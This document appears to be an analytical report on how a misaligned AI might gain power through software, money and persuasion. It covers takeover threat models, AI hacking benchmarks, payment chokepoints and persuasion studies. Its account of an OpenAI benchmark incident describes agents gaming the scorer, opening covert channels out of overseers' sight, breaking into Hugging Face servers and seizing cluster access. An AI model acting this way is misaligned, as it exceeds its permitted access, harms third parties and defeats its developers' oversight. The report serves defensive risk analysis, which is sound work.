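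Their forecasts differ accordingly. In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases this partly on his years of writing about robots. The delivery robots he saw at a university six years before the debate seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, and AI has been improving much faster than machinery. If humanoid robots are already mechanically good enough, better software could quickly make them useful, which would support Cotra's view. If their hands and motors are the problem, they are more likely to spread slowly, as the delivery robots have.

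### Which AIs would have a reason to wait

An AI that had long-term goals and understood that it depended on people would wait until machines could replace them. That wait would last perhaps a decade by Cotra's forecast and much longer by Lee's, and people might discover what the AI wants and stop it in that time.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer might replace it with a newer model that has different goals, or a rival AI might act first. An AI that expected to be retired within a year might prefer a poor chance of success now to a good one in ten years. It could also misjudge its chances. If it overestimated its ability to run a power grid, for example, the difficulty of the task would not deter it. METR found in early 2026 that AI agents were much weaker at strategic judgement than at well-defined technical work.

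The argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts this, and notes that some people kill others and then themselves. It adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. That makes a deliberate takeover less likely, but such an AI could still do great damage while pursuing a short-term goal.

The argument also doesn't protect people from an AI that keeps them alive and working. Lee agrees with Cotra that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces who followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might be enough with sufficient automation. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep a large society functioning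 and reasonably cooperative, and those workers could bring it down by refusing to work. If it needs only a few thousand, it might be able to pay or threaten them, and everyone else would lose their leverage even though the AI still couldn't survive without human help.

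## Harm and influence through software

An AI that still needed people to run the factories could do harm or gain influence through software, which would require hardly any equipment of the AI's own. Millions of computers run the same programs, so someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program and works out how to exploit it can often use the same method on every machine that lacks a fix. Attacking each additional machine takes almost no extra work, and the victims supply the hardware and electricity.

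An early example is the Morris worm of 1988, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) cites to show how even simple autonomy can lead to a loss of control. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself across the Internet far more often than he had intended. It disrupted an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet at the time.

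A frontier AI model is far too big to spread by copying itself onto each machine it attacks, but it doesn't have to run on those machines. It can stay on a few servers with AI chips and send small, ordinary programs and commands to its targets.

### The Hugging Face incident

This is roughly what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model did most of what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,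 2026) attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board that agents in other sandboxes could read, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents eventually sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the attackers ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied private code and took some internal data.

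METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face together, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. News reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, which they had worked out within hours of finding one another. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but in both its account and the investigators', the agents were trying to get a passing score.

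The incident therefore suggests that AI systems can do serious damage for a trivial reason, but it is poor evidence that they seek power over people. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Others risked failing their own tests to get information for the group, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they say were often unreliable. Their counts are approximate, and they focused almost entirely on the week of 7 to 13 July. The intrusion itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face recorded it before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

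### Whose machines the agents used and what stopped them

The models ran on OpenAI's computing power throughout. Their commands ran in OpenAI's sandboxes, in a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal, and on Hugging Face's servers. The incident was a rogue deployment inside OpenAI that reached other companies over the Internet.

OpenAI also paid for the computing power behind the agents' reasoning. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI let some agents use far more reasoning than its customers can buy. METR estimates that the investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing credits. A rogue AI outside its developer would have to find similar computing power itself before it could run 700 agents at once.

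No single action ended the episode. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion by then or soon afterwards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing who the attacker was. The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July.

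Agents at OpenAI carried on, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July it found a connection between its agents and the Hugging Face break-in, and it announced this the next day. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed.

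Eleven days passed between the first message on the board and the alert, about as long as organisations typically take to notice an intrusion. OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the Internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could turn off the tests quickly, without cutting the electricity, because it controlled the machines.

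Hugging Face had no such control over the agents, but it could still remove them from its own servers. It used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

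### How good models have become at hacking

In July 2025, experts at a Federation of American Scientists meeting broadly agreed that AI had made only an incremental difference to attackers. Criminals were earning plenty of money with their old methods. Models at the time could complete software tasks of about an hour with 50 percent reliability, and were less reliable on longer ones.

Nine months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software first.

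In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a company with a good security team.

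An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines these steps separately. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools.

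A newer version of Mythos has since become the first model to complete all of the Institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview had failed to complete one of these, which simulates an industrial control system, in its first test. In November 2025, the Institute estimated that AI cyber abilities doubled every eight months, which implies slightly less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, though two models are too few to establish a new one.

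None of this led to an immediate wave of disasters. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that early alarm looked excessive, and many security specialists had been calmer than governments from the start. Restricted access may be part of the reason no such wave came, in which case one could still come. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

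If open-weight models' lag of six to seven months in cyber skills applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model by about November. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Restricting access seems to gain several months for repairs, but a rogue AI built on an open-weight model would eventually have the same skills.

### What defenders gain

The same skills help the people who repair software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. One clear advantage for defenders is that they can search their own code before they release it.

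AI could also make some flaws impossible. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit this work unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and a model that writes nonsense has to try again.

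The main obstacle to proving software secure used to be the labor it took. Proving the security of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs use. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first.

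This is a large gain, but a proof covers only the property someone chose to state, sometimes under narrow conditions. It also can't stop an intruder who has a valid password. The experts at the 2025 meeting expected attackers to rely more on deceiving people as software improved.

Fixes also have to reach the machines. Suppose 8 million computers have the same flaw, and half of those still unprotected install the fix every 30 days. After 90 days, a million would still be open to attack. If half installed it every week, about a thousand would be. This difference matters much more when an AI can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours. Epoch AI expects that defenders will have to install fixes much faster if such models become widely available.

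Large technology companies can probably install fixes and build defences quickly. For schools, hospitals and water treatment systems, this can take years, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Participants at the 2025 meeting identified rules, costs and overworked staff as bigger obstacles than technology. A hospital can't restart every machine the day a fix comes out, and somebody has to check that the fix won't break anything.

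### Could AI take over the Internet?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Amodei, 2026). A botnet is a network of computers that an intruder controls without their owners' permission. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that the July agents did little harm because their abilities were limited, and that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could be catastrophic.

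Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed with the essay within hours. Franzen also describes evidence that the events of July were not unique. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised messages.

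Sceptics blame the people who ran the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with very poor security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and hides more important issues.

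The sceptics are probably right that negligence was the cause. OpenAI found that some of the cheating had become more common during training because training had rewarded it, and it missed several chances to intervene. But an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers because of its training does the same damage as one that intends harm. Such negligence is also likely to recur while many companies are rushing to test powerful agents. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

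John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers an AI takeover "completely unrealistic" for now because today's cleverest models need massive data centres to run, and few places in the world could host them. This overstates the hardware needed for one copy, since 16 H100s can hold a leading open-weight model, but Thickstun is right that the great majority of computers on the Internet could not hold one.

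An AI on a few servers could control a botnet of millions of machines that each ran only a small program, much as human criminals do. But the botnet would rely on those servers for anything that required intelligence. If people found the servers and turned them off, the remaining programs would be ordinary malicious software, which is a nuisance to remove but can't generate new attacks. Whether a botnet could be as persistent as Amodei fears would therefore depend on whether the AI could keep a safe place to run.

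The phrase "the entire internet" also seems too strong. The Internet has no centre, which makes it hard to shut down and would also make it hard to capture. Its machines have many owners and run many kinds of software, and a flaw in one program doesn't give an attacker access to the others. An AI could still do enormous damage with a small fraction of the world's computers. Amodei's dates reflect a worry about the pace of progress, not a calculation.

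### What two failures show about recovery

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident, but it gives some idea of how much harm software can cause. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals, banks and government offices lost access to their systems. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. It would take about 37 such outages to cause $200 billion of damage.

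CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could no longer receive a correction over the network, so somebody had to repair them one at a time. If each of the 8.5 million had taken 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken more than 1,000 years of full-time work. Most machines were working again within ten days, because many technicians worked at once and some machines recovered after repeated restarts. Delta Air Lines still cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

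The 2024 outage spread quickly through software, but much of the recovery was slow because people had to go from desk to desk to fix the machines. A deliberate attack could take longer to repair. In 2024, everyone soon knew the cause, the data were intact, and nobody was trying to break the machines again.

In December 2015, hackers attacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They switched off substations remotely, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Staff restored power in between one and six hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. The hackers had also damaged the companies' computers, so the grid had to run with less automation for months.

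The attackers prepared for six months but cut power for at most six hours, because people could run the equipment without the software. A capable AI might prepare much faster and attack many companies at once, but it would find it much harder to stop a person with a key to the substation from closing a switch. Manual operation requires enough trained people to visit all the sites, though, and a company that normally runs its substations from a distant control room may have few of them. An attack on a whole country would stretch those crews much further than the attack on three regions did.

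### Limits that defenders can build

Operators can run a plant manually only if its equipment still works, and software can sometimes break equipment. Around 2009, the Stuxnet program destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of that particular plant. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. A plant without spares would have to wait for new equipment to be made, and large power transformers can take two years or more to arrive. Spares can cut an outage from years to days or weeks, but they cost money and often fit only one kind of site.

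For data, the equivalent is a backup disconnected from the network, where an intruder can't reach it to delete it. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya wiped the shipping company Maersk's systems around the world, including nearly every copy of the records that control who can log in. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken its server offline. According to its chairman, Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while staff handled much of the cargo by hand.

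Maersk was lucky to have that copy. A company can get the same protection deliberately, but it has to keep the backup recent and practise restoring it. It also has to make sure the intruder is gone before it restores anything, or the restored machines may fall to the same attack. A backup can't undo the theft of private data.

An AI seeking lasting influence through a botnet would be limited by its need for the victims' computers to stay on and connected. Each power station it disabled would take some of its own machines offline, so it would have a reason to stay quiet and keep the infrastructure working. An AI that only wanted to do damage would have no such reason, and how much it could do would depend heavily on earlier preparations, such as training utility staff to run substations by hand. Such preparations are easy to cut in years without attacks, when dropping them saves money and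 has no visible effect.

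## Money and payment systems

A rogue AI running outside its developer's systems would have to break into computers or pay for them. If it had money, it could also buy services and hire people. An AI could misuse the financial system without keeping any money, by disrupting markets or payments.

### What agents can earn

The most direct evidence comes from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026 by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each thought up five businesses and tried to sell to real customers. All 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports totals of 12 sales, $825.91 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, not counting the cost of running the models. OpenAI's model lost the least money but made no sales.

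Renting 16 H100s for 77 hours would cost about $3,100 to $4,900 at the prices Air and colleagues give. The combined revenue of all 15 businesses would have covered between a sixth and a quarter of the rent for one copy of a one-terabyte model, before any other expenses. The test was very short, though, and few human businesses make a profit in their first three days.

An AI called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

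Agents do better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run an imaginary vending machine business for a year, and the best model as of September 2026 finished with about $15,500 on average. That would rent one A100 for roughly a year, which is enough for a small model but far too little for a frontier one.

An AI could also sell its labour. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent reached that standard on 15.8 percent of projects, while less than a year earlier the figure was 2.5 percent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, and none met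 the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The 15.8 percent is a share of projects, not of earnings. The Center let the best agent spend up to $150 on each project. If the agent spent the full amount every time, it would spend about $950 for each project a client would accept. An agent that took only the jobs it was good at would spend far less, but it would have to know which jobs those were. An AI judge that the Center built to grade the work accepted two to three times as many of the newest models' projects as people did.

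### What agents could take

METR's 2024 threat model supposed that rogue agents could support themselves partly through fraud. The best public measurements of what agents could steal come from tests on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. A flaw can let someone take the money. Researchers test agents on private copies, so nobody loses anything.

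The simulated totals have become large:

| Study | Simulated takings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme (late 2025) | Up to $4.6 million |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | $35 million |
| Ohio State University and University of Washington (June 2026) | $57.4 million |

The Decoder reported the total for late 2025. The $35 million comes from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which used 12 contracts robbed too recently for the thefts to be in the models' training data. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 older cases. The studies used different contracts, so the table doesn't measure a growth rate.

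A sum of $35 million would cover about a year's rent on the 1,600 H100s needed to run a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model. But the contracts in these tests had all been robbed before, so the totals depend heavily on how much the original thieves found. The 2025 study also had agents search 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 took a simulated $3,694 from them at a cost of about $3,476, for a profit of about $218.

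Models have improved a great deal since then, so the profit would probably be higher now. Still, a thief can empty a contract only once, and an AI would compete with human thieves and the people trying to fix the flaws. Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, put all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at about $3.4 billion. If a rogue AI had carried out all of them, it could have paid for less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year. Theft could plausibly support a small rogue population, but it's a poor way to pay for a very large one.

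### Payment services for AI agents

In June 2026, people still mostly used AI agents for shopping recommendations and made the payments themselves, according to *Agents of change* (2026), a speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. But Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live purchases by agents in July. By October, Meta said 10 million Americans had downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, shopping was its most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

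Banks must check who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a human or company has to be the customer and answer for what the agent spends. Banks and card networks are now working on an equivalent called "know your agent", an attempt to verify who or what is spending the money (Gordon 2026, *Know your agent*). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly 2026) reports that Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business Kinexys and the payment companies BILL and Billtrust were running pilots in November.

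Rules for AI agents that move money are less advanced than the products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority its user has given it, and who is accountable, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In September, US lawmakers were still discussing who is responsible when an agent moves money, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

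Most of this work is about fraud and mistaken purchases, but it would also help against misaligned AI because it ties each payment to somebody investigators can contact. It helps less if an agent spends a real customer's money on something the customer didn't want. Spending limits and human approval of unusual payments are more useful in that case, and they work whether the agent is misaligned or has made a mistake.

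Stablecoins are another way for agents to pay. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. It can change hands many times before anyone redeems it, and US regulators are working out how customer identification should apply along the way, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026). The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends in its *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (March 2026) that issuers be able to freeze or withdraw coins and that they check customers at redemption.

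### How fast finance fails and how fast people can stop it

On 6 May 2010, an investment company used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the level of the US stock market. The program adjusted its selling to trading volume but not to price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next twenty.

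The exchange's computers automatically paused futures trading for five seconds, which stopped the fall in futures, and buyers came back when trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the pause didn't cover them. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software error. Its staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth began running old code that bought and sold shares without stopping. It made more than 4 million trades. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse. Knight needed a rescue within days.

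The market as a whole moved too little that morning to trigger a general halt. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 150 shares involved, and Knight bore the rest of the loss. Exchanges generally reverse trades when the price was clearly wrong, not because the buyer's software was faulty. A misaligned trading agent could therefore ruin the firm that used it while everybody else's systems worked as intended.

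In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the central bank's dollars. The New York Fed held back 30 of them. Of the five it paid, one for $20 million came back after another bank queried a spelling mistake. The other four, worth $81 million, reached accounts in the Philippines, and almost all of that money was gone before the receiving bank froze the accounts.

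About 91 percent of the attempted theft failed, although the thieves had convincing orders from a real central bank. This was partly luck, because an address in the orders reportedly happened to match a name on a sanctions list, and an AI might not make the thieves' spelling mistakes. But the payments also had to pass through several institutions in different countries. Any of them could stop a payment that seemed odd, and the thieves controlled the computers of only one.

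### If many agents trade alike

The 2010 crash involved programs reacting to one another, and central banks worry that AI agents could do the same on a larger scale. In 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* described how AI trading might lead firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress, which would amplify shocks. This could happen without any agent trying to cause harm.

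Breeden says that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. But she expects this could change quickly, and says the danger would be greater if agents' objectives drifted from their original ones. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened. The Bank is running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features of agents produce herding.

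Lack of variety is part of the problem. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned about institutions' reliance on the same few models, data sources and cloud companies, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The warning comes from the Board's June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Board has since finalised 12 sound practices but cannot enforce them.

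Breeden suggests that markets may need guardrails for faulty AI models similar to circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, pause again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, these rules halted trading four times in eight trading days, and prices kept falling until 23 March. Halts work well when machines have pushed prices to levels nobody believes are right, but much less well when investors have a real reason to sell.

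A cyberattack on the payment system could give them one. Breeden calls AI's hacking abilities her most immediate concern for financial stability. She asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. As with substations, the harm would depend largely on how well people had practised working without the usual systems.

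### Who can stop the money

Finance has many chokepoints, and almost all of them are institutions. A bank needs electricity and computers, but its power over a customer comes from the right to refuse a payment. The four tests give different results for each kind of institution:

| Chokepoint | Does a rogue AI need it? | Would closing it work soon? | Are there substitutes? | Can someone act in time? |
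|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement systems, which make the final transfers between banks | For ordinary money | Yes, but for everyone | Very few | Yes, at enormous cost to others |
| Exchanges | Only to trade or disrupt markets | Within seconds | Other markets | Yes, with automatic halts |
| Banks and card networks | For most purchases | Yes, for the account they freeze | Other banks, with their own checks | If they notice before the money leaves |
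| Stablecoin issuers | If it holds their coins | Yes, for the coins they freeze | Other digital currencies | If someone has identified the coins |
| Sellers of computing and goods | Yes, unless it steals what it needs | Yes, for anything not yet delivered | Many for small orders, few for large ones | If they know who is buying |

Shutting down a settlement system would stop wages and food deliveries along with the AI, as cutting the power to a region would. Freezing one account harms few other people, and the bank can undo it if it made a mistake. Account freezes therefore make finance a better place to act on weak evidence than the power grid or the chip factories.

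The last row of the table matters most, because an AI can't use money until somebody accepts it. An AI could hold millions in digital currency and still have to persuade a cloud company to rent it servers. That company can refuse even if every bank has missed the problem. But if the AI has already paid for a year of computing, freezing its funds won't turn off the servers, and someone would have to ask the cloud company to shut them down.

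### What money cannot buy quickly

A rogue AI with $10 billion could rent a few thousand chips within days, if the seller accepted it as a customer. It could not buy a working advanced chip factory, because very few exist, their owners would not sell one to an unknown buyer, and governments would not allow the sale. Building a new one would take years and require experience that money can't quickly buy. Large power transformers also have long waiting lists, and getting one sooner usually means taking another customer's place in the queue, which that customer would notice.

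Purchases that take a long time also leave the most records. A factory needs permits, insurance and a payroll, and each involves people who want to know who the owner is. Large orders of AI chips go through a handful of manufacturers, and exports of the best chips may need a government licence. An AI could therefore be easy to find even if it paid for everything honestly.

Small purchases also leave records, such as invoices and card payments, but these look like millions of others. The bill for renting 16 H100s would not stand out by its size, though investigators who already suspected the customer for another reason could use it to find the machines.

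## Persuasion and people who act for an AI

An AI with money can also pay people to do physical work. A substation technician can open or close a switch for it, and a courier can deliver a parcel without knowing what is inside. An AI that can pay, persuade or deceive people into doing such work can act in the physical world even if robots stay clumsy for decades.

The number of people an AI would need depends on its aim. To keep running, it might need only one person willing to sign a rental contract. To do a particular kind of damage, it might need somebody with access to a particular building. Lee estimates that it would need tens of millions of people to run a whole society through human workers.

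### What a conversation can change

In December 2025, Science and Nature published large studies of how well chatbots change political opinions. The Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included 76,977 adults in the UK. Each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, people who had a persuasive conversation ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who hadn't. Talking with a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

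*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a Nature study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), tested chatbots during election campaigns. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). That is about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the chatbot's effect remained after 41 days. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so results might differ in real campaigns.

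Neither study compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did so in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and four world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
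|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

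This decay would be a problem for an AI that wanted to change a country's politics, because it would have to keep talking to people for years. If the AI only needed someone to do one task that afternoon, it would not matter whether the person changed their mind months later.

### More claims, and more false ones

The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. In the Science study, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well. Giving the model personal information about its listener added less than one point to its persuasive effect.

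The AI's speed also helped. The elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in a meeting or a one-page memo. Even so, the slowed-down AI matched some of the world's best debaters, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

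Larger models were more persuasive, but the later stages of training mattered at least as much as size. Using ten times as much computing for training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, apparently similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, the researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. With its help, a small open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. The Llama model would fit on one gaming graphics card, though the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o. A shortage of chips would hardly limit an AI whose main activity was talking to people.

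Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of those were inaccurate. Models seem to run out of true claims when they make many. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information didn't make it more convincing.

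People were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied. An official's own impression of a conversation would therefore be a poor safeguard against a misaligned AI that wanted to mislead them. The AI still could not count on every falsehood going unnoticed, because officials can check claims and have colleagues who know the subject.

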